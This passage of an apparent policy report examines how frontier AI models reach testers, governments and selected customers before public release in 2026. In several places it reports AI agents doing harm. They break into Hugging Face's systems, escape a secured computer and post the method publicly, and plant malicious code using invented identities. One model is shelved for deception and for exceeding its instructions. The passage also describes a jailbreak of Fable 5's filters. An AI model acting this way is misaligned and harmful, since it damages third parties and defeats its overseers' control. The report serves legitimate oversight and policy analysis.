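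An incident in 2026 supported much of the argument. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, when its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. GPT-5.6 Sol was involved. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased model that OpenAI had not named also played a key role, and that OpenAI later deactivated it. OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards then on its commercial products would have prevented the breach.

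According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company responded by pausing some of its frontier training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring, and did not restart one large run until August 28. It now accepts that a model's unauthorized actions are a danger during internal development as well as after launch. By the time it launched GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI also required an alignment evaluation before staff could use such models.

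Early versions of Mythos Preview also surprised Anthropic. During one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher. The model succeeded, then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. In another case it published internal code against an employee's wishes. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions, and admitted that it had not known how risky those versions were when it first let staff use them. The 24-hour review had found no sign of coherent harmful goals, but it had not revealed the full danger of the model taking reckless shortcuts.

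In February and March 2026, METR assessed four developers for a more serious risk, that a group of AI agents could run without human knowledge or permission. It found that internal agents could plausibly have started a small operation of this kind, but could not have made it very hard to stop. METR expected this to change as models improved. The developers could redact information, and any of them could have withdrawn silently, so the assessment depended partly on what they chose to share.

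A model can pose these dangers without advancing the frontier. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face breach, although it was less capable than Astra, which did not take part. A model's danger depends on its security, permissions and monitoring as well as its abilities, while whether its existence advances the frontier depends only on how its abilities compare with those of other models. For example, encrypting a model's weights makes them harder to steal but doesn't change what the model can do.

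Conversely, a model could be the best in the world at proving theorems and pose little danger on a well-guarded server. METR's argument is therefore a strong reason to begin safeguards early, but it does not establish that internal use advances the frontier, which depends on the separate evidence about research feedback. Theft does connect the two questions, because a thief who steals the world's best model gains a capability the public does not have.

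### Results published without the model

A developer can publish a model's results without releasing the model. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers with results that an internal Claude model had found in lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. According to The Record, one paper describes a new attack, while the other three support the security of some lattice systems. Six OpenAI papers followed, dated December 4. GeekRadar reported that in these papers an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology.

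Mathematicians and cryptographers could use these results immediately. Competitors learned that a model could produce them, which is an advance in the knowledge sense even if the papers give no details of how the model works. But nobody outside the company gained a better model, so mathematicians could build on the disproof without being able to use the model on a different conjecture.

Published results show competitors that the model can solve a problem of a certain difficulty at least once. A few papers do not show how often the model succeeds or what each success costs, because a company is much more likely to publish its successes than its failed attempts. A competitor might still start a similar project, so competitive pressure could rise while public access stays the same.

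The public learned about GPT-6 Astra's abilities only a few weeks before customers could use it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the results of the company's latest internal tests. The night before, the company had concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the most serious level in its safety framework. On September 1, it confirmed that Astra had reached that level and said the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and an operating system and turned them into working attacks. Customers got the model later that week. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, added that the model had already helped to solve long-standing mathematical problems.

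These announcements also served a safety purpose. OpenAI said it made the August announcement to be open with the public and security experts. The announcement gave defenders almost a month to prepare for the launch, though it gave competitors the same notice.

### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking with the user (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain added that OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as for customers.

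The Wall Street Journal had broken the story earlier that day. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, recounts the Journal's report that the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. If it was, and no rival secretly had a better model, it advanced the frontier in the existence sense before OpenAI decided whether to release it.

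The cancellation prevented an advance in access. Customers could not use GPT-6.1 Astra for their own work, and rivals could not distill it by sending it requests. It had a smaller effect on what competitors knew. They learned that OpenAI had trained the model and found its behavior unacceptable, which could warn them about problems in their own more independent agents. The news probably reduced competitive pressure on any company that had feared an October launch.

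Research feedback depends on what OpenAI's staff did with the model, which a release decision does not settle. A company can cancel a launch and still use the model to write code or generate training data for its successor. The behavior that made GPT-6.1 Astra unfit for customers would also make it risky for that work, since a deceptive model with access to training code could do serious damage. Researchers might still use it under close supervision, or study it to find out what had gone wrong. Either could help them build a better successor, even if no customer ever used the model.

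OpenAI could also deactivate GPT-6.1 Astra, as it did with the unnamed model in the Hugging Face breach. That would stop any further research feedback from the model. Deleting the weights as well would remove the risk of theft, unless someone had already copied them, and the best remaining model would again set the frontier. But OpenAI's researchers would still know how they had trained Astra, so they could probably build a second model of the same capability in less time.

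## Outside red teamers and government testers

What external testers can learn about a new model depends mainly on which version they get, how deeply they can examine it and how much time they have.

### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos 5.1

OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 was an early large-scale example. In the system card published at the model's launch in March 2023, OpenAI reported that more than 50 outside experts had taken part, in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security. They tested early versions of GPT-4 and later ones with unfinished safeguards. OpenAI used their findings to improve those safeguards, for example by collecting more data to train the model to refuse to help make dangerous chemicals.

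One participant was the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. The center tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and in preliminary experiments it could not. The center could not fine-tune GPT-4. It also never had the final version, which OpenAI described as better at solving problems, so its results are good evidence about the launched model only if the two versions are similar enough.

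METR's 2026 work on Claude Mythos 5.1 had the narrower purpose of judging how far the model could automate AI research. Anthropic gave METR ten business days of API access, including access to the model's step-by-step reasoning. In one of METR's three tests, a restricted version of a public competition in training a small language model quickly, Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than the public models Fable 5 and Opus 5. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models specifically for tasks like this. Mythos 5.1 fell short of human experts on the other two tests, which required open-ended research and conceptual reasoning.

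These tests only supplemented METR's main evidence, most of which came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one of its researchers. METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 was probably more capable than any public model at the time. It expected the model to speed up researchers noticeably but not to automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. It also suspected that Anthropic's staff had overestimated their gains from the earlier Mythos Preview when they put them at about 4×. METR also used a source it could not disclose, so outsiders cannot fully check its reasoning.

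The choice of version can change a test's result. On most interfaces, when the filters on Fable 5.1 flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. The filters intervened so consistently in Anthropic's hacking tests that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. A tester with only the public version would therefore, in effect, have measured Opus 4.8. Anthropic ran its own hacking tests on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off. Someone testing the filters needs them on, which is one reason developers supply several versions.

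### The American and British institutes

The US testing body, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In May 2026, CAISI announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently provide CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed. Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings, where officials can compare a model's answers with information they could not show to a company.

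The public may learn the results of a government test from the company that made the model. Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards before putting the model back into service. It then reported that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is useful evidence, but Anthropic chose which part of the government's assessment to include in its announcement.

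Anthropic has also given the UK institute, AISI, extensive access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that by September 2025, government researchers had received Anthropic's systems at multiple stages of development, along with internal security information. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes AISI's tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack.

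Two months later, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release on September 1, and people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision caused concern in the British government. Similar American organizations did get access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which mentions fears of growing protectionism among American developers. The British government said that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic.

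The reason for the refusal is unclear. Mythos 5, the previous model, was also available only to selected American organizations, but AISI had still been able to test it. In those tests, AISI recorded 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the 19. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no harm outside the test. AISI had turned on internet access and turned off the developer's cyber safeguards, so the results do not show how the model behaves for ordinary customers.

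Anthropic blamed failures in both security controls and the model's behavior, and paused some external cyber evaluations. This could explain its caution with AISI, although Ticong treats the question as open. AISI missed the period before launch when its findings could have changed the safeguards. Testers that depend on a developer's consent can get deep access to one model and no access to the next.

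### The order of June 2, 2026

The American government's plan for earlier access comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. He gave several departments 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified benchmarking process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

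The second was a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". It can also work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days therefore come before the first release to partners, which can be well before the public launch. If a company plans to give a model to selected partners on June 30 and to everyone on September 1, the government could have it from May 31, three months before the public. The word "other" also implies that the government is a trusted partner as well as an examiner.

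A "covered frontier model" need not advance the frontier, because its status depends on whether its hacking ability exceeds a threshold. If three companies in turn build equally capable models above the threshold, all three models can qualify, although only the first advanced the frontier. A model could also be the best in the world at mathematics and not qualify, because its hacking ability falls below the threshold. The label suits a government worried about cyberattacks, but a promise not to advance the frontier would need a different definition.

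The access period is also hard to apply to models that a company intends to keep to itself. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report mentions two models, known only as Model 1 and Model 2, that the company has no plans to release publicly. If such a model never goes to partners either, there is no release date to count back 30 days from. The developer can still ask for a decision on whether the model is covered, but the order sets no time for access to it.

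An earlier draft from May allowed up to 90 days of government access. Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days, according to the Washington lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) presented the cut to 30 days as a concession to business. Even so, 30 days is about twice as long as the ten business days METR had with Mythos 5.1. A longer period lets testers try more attacks, but it can also delay access for partners who would use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The final text also gave a consulting role to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes CAISI.

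The order rules out using its section on frontier models to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so companies can release a model without asking. But this clause limits only what officials may do under that section, and the government has other powers. In the same month, it temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which kept foreign users from using either model. A company deciding whether to volunteer a model for testing would know that the government might intervene in its release even if it refused.

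Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm, raised a similar concern about the word "voluntary". The government might use early access to impose informal requirements or extract concessions from developers. Because the threshold is classified, the government could also widen or narrow the range of models under review without telling the public. There is a plausible reason to keep the test questions secret, since a published list of hacking tests could help developers train their models to pass and show attackers what officials worry about. This is a much weaker reason to hide how long officials have access or what they may do with a model.

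### The unpublished August framework

The White House finished the framework by its August 1 deadline, just after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. An official confirmed on August 3 that the details were final, but did not immediately explain how the government would measure hacking ability or report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), published the same day, reports that the White House also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

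*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people familiar with the policy who said it would not apply to open-weight models. This exemption makes sense if the aim is to test the most capable models, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. But if the aim is to catch dangers while somebody can still act on them, testing before release is most valuable for open-weight models that are capable enough to be dangerous, because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

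On September 9, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish the White House AI framework. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the groups welcomed the effort to make AI safer but wanted the rules for reviewing frontier systems to be public and the process transparent. CBS News reported the next day that the White House had still not released the text. By then, Anthropic had launched Fable 5.1 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, two of the year's most capable models, while the public could not read the terms of the government's testing program.

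### Auditors for six companies

A separate arrangement concerns the companies' controls more than their models. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of checks, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

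- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone else.

A red teamer might test whether a model can break out of a secured computer, while an auditor might check whether the company would notice, who would hear about it and whether anyone would fix the problem. The auditor may need company records and interviews with staff more than unlimited access to the model. Because the controls cover training, the audit could begin long before red teamers have a finished model to test, and could include models the company never releases.

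The accord originally had no dates. On December 3, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a plan for their technical controls by December 31, 2026. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

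Minimum internal standards for the controls are due on January 31, 2027, a month after the companies hire the auditors. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by that date. Auditors who start early could help set good standards, but they would be judging controls they helped design. If they wait for the standards, the first audit probably can't begin before February.

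### Whether testing advances the frontier

Testing arguably does not advance the frontier, because few people take part, they are allowed to use the model only to evaluate it, and they have no right to use its outputs for their own work. A biologist who gets a model to suggest a better enzyme during a red-teaming exercise cannot use the suggestion in her own research. She loses access when the test ends, and can then do no more with AI than she could before.

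Giving outside testers access to a model usually does not amount to releasing it. More than 50 experts tested GPT-4, but this was not a small launch, because none of them received the model to use in their own jobs. Testing also does not change whether a model outperforms all other existing models.

Knowledge is different because one person can pass it on. The ten-day test of Mythos 5.1 gave METR reason to think the model was better than any publicly available one. A non-disclosure agreement can keep such a conclusion from rivals for a while, but a tester who later joins a competitor will still know which goals are within reach, even if they keep every confidential detail secret.

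Competitors usually learn little more from the publication of testers' findings, because developers tend to publish them when they announce the model. METR's conclusions about Mythos 5.1 appeared in the system card dated September 1, the day of the launch, when competitors could already try Fable 5.1 for themselves. Competitors can learn more from findings about models that stay restricted. AISI's results for Mythos Preview gave outsiders independent evidence of its hacking ability while only Anthropic's partners could use it. Even the brief statement that CAISI had tested unreleased state-of-the-art models revealed that such models existed, though not whose they were or what they could do.

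Evaluation can also help a developer build its next model, if testers find weaknesses the company did not know about. So far the clearest examples concern safeguards. AISI's findings led Anthropic to change its defenses, and findings from the experts who tested GPT-4 led OpenAI to train it to refuse more requests. METR found a weakness in capability, which was that Mythos 5.1 lacked the judgment of an expert researcher. But the Anthropic researcher METR interviewed had the same impression, so the company probably learned little that would speed up its work.

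A test that officially stays within the evaluator's systems can still affect other people. The agent that tried to plant code in an open-source project during AISI's tests was dealing with a real maintainer who had not agreed to take part. An outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic rated that incident low severity. Neither case gave anyone a new tool, so neither widened access, but both weaken the assumption that a small group of testers will have little effect on the outside world.

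### Governments as both testers and users

The promise not to use a model's outputs is hardest to rely on when the tester is a government. Under the White House order, the NSA's director decides which models are covered, and the NSA is part of the Department of War. By May 2026 that department had agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order also directs officials to help agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

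These uses may be valuable, and better protection for rural hospitals is one of the order's stated aims, but they are not tests. If officials receive a model on May 31, run a benchmark for a week and then use it to search government networks for weaknesses, access advances for that agency in the first week of June, because its staff can now do work that they could not do with any earlier model. The agency is then in a similar position to a company in an enterprise preview, except that it gets the model first.

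In cybersecurity, it is hard to separate testing a model from using it, even with good intentions. A chemist can ask a model for a dangerous recipe and destroy the answer. But if a tester asks a model to find an unknown flaw in a popular browser and it succeeds, the tester has found a real flaw, which is useful outside the test. Reporting it to the browser's developer helps millions of people, while an intelligence agency could keep it as a weapon. The order also creates a clearinghouse, with the NSA among those setting it up, to find and validate software flaws and coordinate repairs, so the government has an official channel for acting on such discoveries.

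The order provides for limits on use, as well as for confidentiality, protection against insiders and respect for intellectual property. If properly enforced, the limits on use could keep evaluation separate from operations. But as of September 10, the White House had not published the framework that would spell them out, so people outside the program could not tell whether an agency that received a model for testing could also use it in its operations.

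Government testing can create competitive pressure even without any such use. NIST says one purpose of CAISI's agreements is a clear understanding of AI capabilities and of international competition. Tests serve that purpose well only if officials learn something they would act on. If alarming results convince officials of a model's ability and lead their government to restrict exports, spend more on defense or press its own companies to move faster, the model has changed that government's plans before the public has used it.

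### Whether testers count as insiders

Authors disagree about whether outside testers count as part of the company. Partnership on AI groups testers with the developer's staff, so a model that fifty red teamers can access is still closed. Under Stix and colleagues' exclusive definition, read literally, giving METR a single API key ends internal deployment.

Partnership on AI's grouping better reflects what ordinary testers do. They examine the model for a short time, usually under confidentiality agreements, and the developer uses the results in its own decisions. If exclusivity is read literally, a company could escape any rule about internal deployment by inviting one outside expert to test its model for an afternoon. A defender of exclusivity could reply that testers act on the developer's behalf and so don't count as separate users. That reply works for a contractor but less well for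 a government institute, which tests for the public's benefit and may want to share what it learns with other agencies.

Counting testers as insiders because there are only "a few" of them also requires a limit, and no number is an obvious choice. Fifty experts looking for dangerous behavior give the public no new capability, but a single bank that uses the model to write its trading software gains one. What people may do with the model is therefore a better test than how many of them there are. Charnock and colleagues' definition follows a similar logic, so a model can still be in internal deployment while outsiders evaluate it.

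If people are sorted by purpose, the same organization can have both insiders and outside users. An NSA analyst who measures a model's hacking ability would count as an insider, while a colleague who uses the same model to defend a military network would count as an outside user. If the first analyst starts defending the network too, her status changes even though her model, employer and login stay the same. The developer would need usage logs or an enforceable agreement to know when that happened, and a classified network could prevent it from seeing the logs.

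Judging access by its purpose also gives better incentives to a company that has promised not to advance the frontier. If external testing broke the promise, the company could keep its word by skipping the tests, and its staff would still have the model. But if the promise exempted anyone the company called a tester, the company could give favored customers early access under that label. An exemption for evaluation would have to require testers to give up both the model and any right to exploit its outputs when they finish. That condition could cover METR's ten days with Mythos 5.1 but would exclude an agency that moves from testing a model to using it.

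## Enterprise previews and trusted-access programs

Selected customers, unlike testers, get a new model early to use in their own work. Many pay for it, and they keep what they make with it, such as repaired software or a financial analysis.

Companies sometimes describe customers' early use as testing. Before Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, the payments company Stripe used it in what Anthropic called early testing. In one day, the model made a change across 50 million lines of code that would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand. If Stripe kept the new code, it was already a customer for the purposes of this report.

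### GPT-4 inside Bing

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Microsoft said the chatbot ran on a new OpenAI model, more powerful than the one behind ChatGPT, but did not name it. People joined a waiting list, and by early March more than a million had tried the preview. OpenAI announced GPT-4 on March 14, and Microsoft confirmed the same day that Bing had been running on an early version of it for five weeks.

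GPT-4's release is usually dated to March 14, but Bing users had some of its abilities in February. Competitors could also try the chatbot, but they had no test scores and could only guess which model it used. Microsoft gained the most because it could build a product on GPT-4 before most other companies could buy access.

The 2026 programs choose organizations based on their work and how they intend to use the model, whereas anyone could join the waitlist for Bing.

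### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, to let organizations use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers can exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

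The terms allow only cybersecurity work, such as searching a partner's code for flaws or simulating an attack on its systems. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

Anthropic's safety policy did not require these limits. According to the model's system card, the company decided against general availability largely because of the model's hacking skills. It hoped to offer everyone other models of this level, which it calls "Mythos-class", once it had strong enough safeguards.

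The partners soon found more flaws than they could easily repair. By late May they had identified over 10,000 of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ (2026). Scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos found another 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them high or critical. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organizations, from more than 15 countries, would join the original 50 or so. The new organizations included providers of power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model.

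Unapproved users had gained access to the model long before this expansion. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum got access on the day of the announcement and kept using the model. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg's source supplied screenshots and a live demonstration but said the group had not used Mythos for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

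The leak gave a few people a better model but did not noticeably widen public access. It matters more for security, because one capable attacker among them could have done serious harm.

### Daybreak

OpenAI announced its own cyber-defense program, Daybreak, on May 11. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, all Glasswing partners, joined at launch, along with Cloudflare, Oracle, Akamai, Fortinet and Zscaler. IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* reports that companies could also ask OpenAI directly to scan their software for flaws.

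Daybreak began with three levels of access. The lowest offered GPT-5.5, which the public already had, with its standard safeguards. At the next level, Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI vetted defenders and then relaxed the filters so that the same model refused fewer of their requests. The third offered a specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to a smaller group.

In June, OpenAI launched the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, still available only to trusted defenders. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of skill with software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. The difference is small enough that defenders may benefit more from the model's fewer refusals than from its specialized training.

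The June expansion also let security companies build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into the products and services they sell, according to ITPro. A hospital that never applied to OpenAI could then benefit from the model through its security supplier. More than 30 open-source projects, including the programming languages Python and Go, agreed to join a related effort to fix flaws.

OpenAI reorganized Daybreak into two tiers in August. Blue covers defensive work, and Red covers riskier testing. Only Red includes the newer GPT-5.6-Cyber (McCann, 2026, *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow*).

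### The June restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic launched one underlying model as two products. Fable 5 was released to the public, nine weeks after the Glasswing announcement, with filters that redirected requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation to the older Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, replaced Mythos Preview for Glasswing partners. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, noted that Anthropic had initially considered Mythos too dangerous to release.

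Three days later, Anthropic shut both products down for everyone. An export-control order from the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either product, whether in the United States or abroad, and the company could not reliably check nationality in real time.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner and Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer. They had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The jailbreak got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting a flaw. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. After further tests, Anthropic reported that several less capable models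 could find the same flaws and every model it tried could write the same exploit.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion had some outside support. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) quotes Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks that other public models did not already pose. The administration said Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

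On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again, but his letter did not lift the restrictions on Fable 5. For the next few days, approved organizations could therefore use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while the public could not use Fable 5.

The government lifted the controls on both products on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public worldwide on July 1. Its new filter blocked the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Mythos 5 remained available only to vetted organizations. In return for the end of the controls, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on rules for future models, according to DW.

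### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it instead began with what its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) calls a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners. Roughly 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name, got access. Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, cost $5 per million tokens sent and $30 per million generated.

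In presenting the preview, OpenAI described Sol's gains in programming and biology as well as cybersecurity, whereas Glasswing was presented as a program for cybersecurity alone. OpenAI offered Sol through both Codex and the API. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that approved organizations could also use versions with relaxed safeguards.

Developers sometimes limit a preview even when they do not consider the model too dangerous for the public. OpenAI judged that Sol did not reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. It accepted the government's request as the best way to get to a wider launch within weeks. But it objected to making such restrictions normal, because they kept the best tools from users, companies and cyber defenders.

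On July 8, the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The public therefore waited at least 12 days longer than the first customers. The table compares the dates for GPT-4 and the main models of 2026.

| Model | Selected customers | General public |
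|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | February 7, 2023, through the Bing preview | March 14, 2023 |
| Mythos Preview | Several weeks before April 7, 2026 | Not released |
| Fable 5 | Before June 9, 2026 | June 9 to 12, then from July 1 |
| Mythos 5 | June 9 to 12, then from June 26 for some American organizations | Not released |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 26, 2026 | July 8, 2026 at the earliest |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Mythos 5.2, for vetted organizations | Fable 5.2, from November 9, 2026 |

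### Who chooses the trusted partners

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the first members of Glasswing and Daybreak themselves. The White House order of June 2 only invited developers to choose trusted partners with officials, but the government gained influence over these choices during the summer.

Annex A of Lutnick's June 26 letter listed the organizations that could use Mythos 5 without an export license, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". More than 100 companies and institutions qualified, but it was unclear which ones (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). After the controls ended, Anthropic continued to coordinate with the government on restoring access for its remaining partners, including those abroad.

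OpenAI said only that it had told the government about its partners' participation, while news reports said the administration had approved the partners. Both accounts could be true, but they suggest different degrees of government control, because a company that tells officials who its customers are may still choose them itself.

In mid-July, CNBC reported that the Trump administration had begun to dictate which companies and other organizations could use the newest models, citing two people familiar with the matter (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official replied that the government does not approve private companies' AI releases. That reply does not rule out control over early access, since officials could choose a developer's first customers without deciding whether the model may eventually launch. In *The White House is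 now deciding who gets access*, Constantin (2026) reported that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak now needed government approval.

Annex A is the stronger evidence because it comes from a signed letter that journalists saw. It shows that the government chose the users of one model for a few days in June. The claim that officials controlled partner lists more generally depends on unnamed sources.

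Five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain what they called its "unpredictable approach", according to Fortune (2026). The unpublished August framework did little to clarify that approach. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that companies were eager to become trusted partners, but people outside the administration did not understand how the program worked.

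Anthropic has since made its own programs more systematic. On October 6 it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, through which security teams apply for one of three levels of access. Glasswing members moved to a level called Specialized Access.

### Growth without a launch

Glasswing grew from about 50 organizations to about 200 in two months. Neither size resembles a public launch, and the next expansion might not either. But five more fourfold increases would bring the total to about 205,000. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, so a program of that size is conceivable. It would reach many of the professionals who wanted such a model, even though Anthropic had never made it generally available.

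The number of organizations also understates how far access has spread. Microsoft and a three-person open-source project each count as one participant, although Microsoft could give the model to far more people. When a security company builds a model into its product, more people can benefit without the developer admitting another organization.

Lower prices also extend access. Mythos 5.2 costs the same as Fable 5.2 and less than a third as much as Mythos Preview, so an approved organization can do three times as much work for the same money, even if the model were no better.

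One could draw the line where a program moves from invitations to applications. In April, a security team unknown to Anthropic could not join Glasswing without an invitation, but by October it could apply and perhaps get access. Accepting applications gives more teams a chance to use the model, but it still falls short of general availability because applicants can fail the vetting and those who pass must accept limits on use.

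Counting users from the start treats each new customer as a small advance in access, so it requires no threshold. But a company that promises not to "launch" a model must decide when these additions amount to a launch. If it waits for an obvious jump in access, it may never have to count the program as a launch.

### One model, two products

Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, and Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organizations can use, share the same underlying model. The public has been using that model's weights since November 9 but still lacks access to some of its capabilities, so whether the model counts as public depends on whether "the model" means the weights or everything they can do.

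On many tasks, Fable and Mythos perform almost equally well. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene. Its early data on Fable 5 showed that more than 95% of sessions never triggered a switch to the older model, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos.

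The distinction matters much more to people who work on the blocked subjects. In June, a programmer could use nearly all of the new model's ability through Fable 5. A biologist usually got answers from Opus 4.8, because the filters caught most requests about biology and chemistry. A penetration tester, who attacks computer systems with their owners' permission to find weaknesses, needed Mythos 5.

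Who gains access first also depends on the task. In April, a bank in Glasswing could use Mythos Preview to search its own software for flaws, but the terms did not allow it to use the model for investment research, its main business. The bank and the public both gained Mythos-class help with investment research when Fable 5 launched in June, so the bank's two-month lead over the public was limited to security work.

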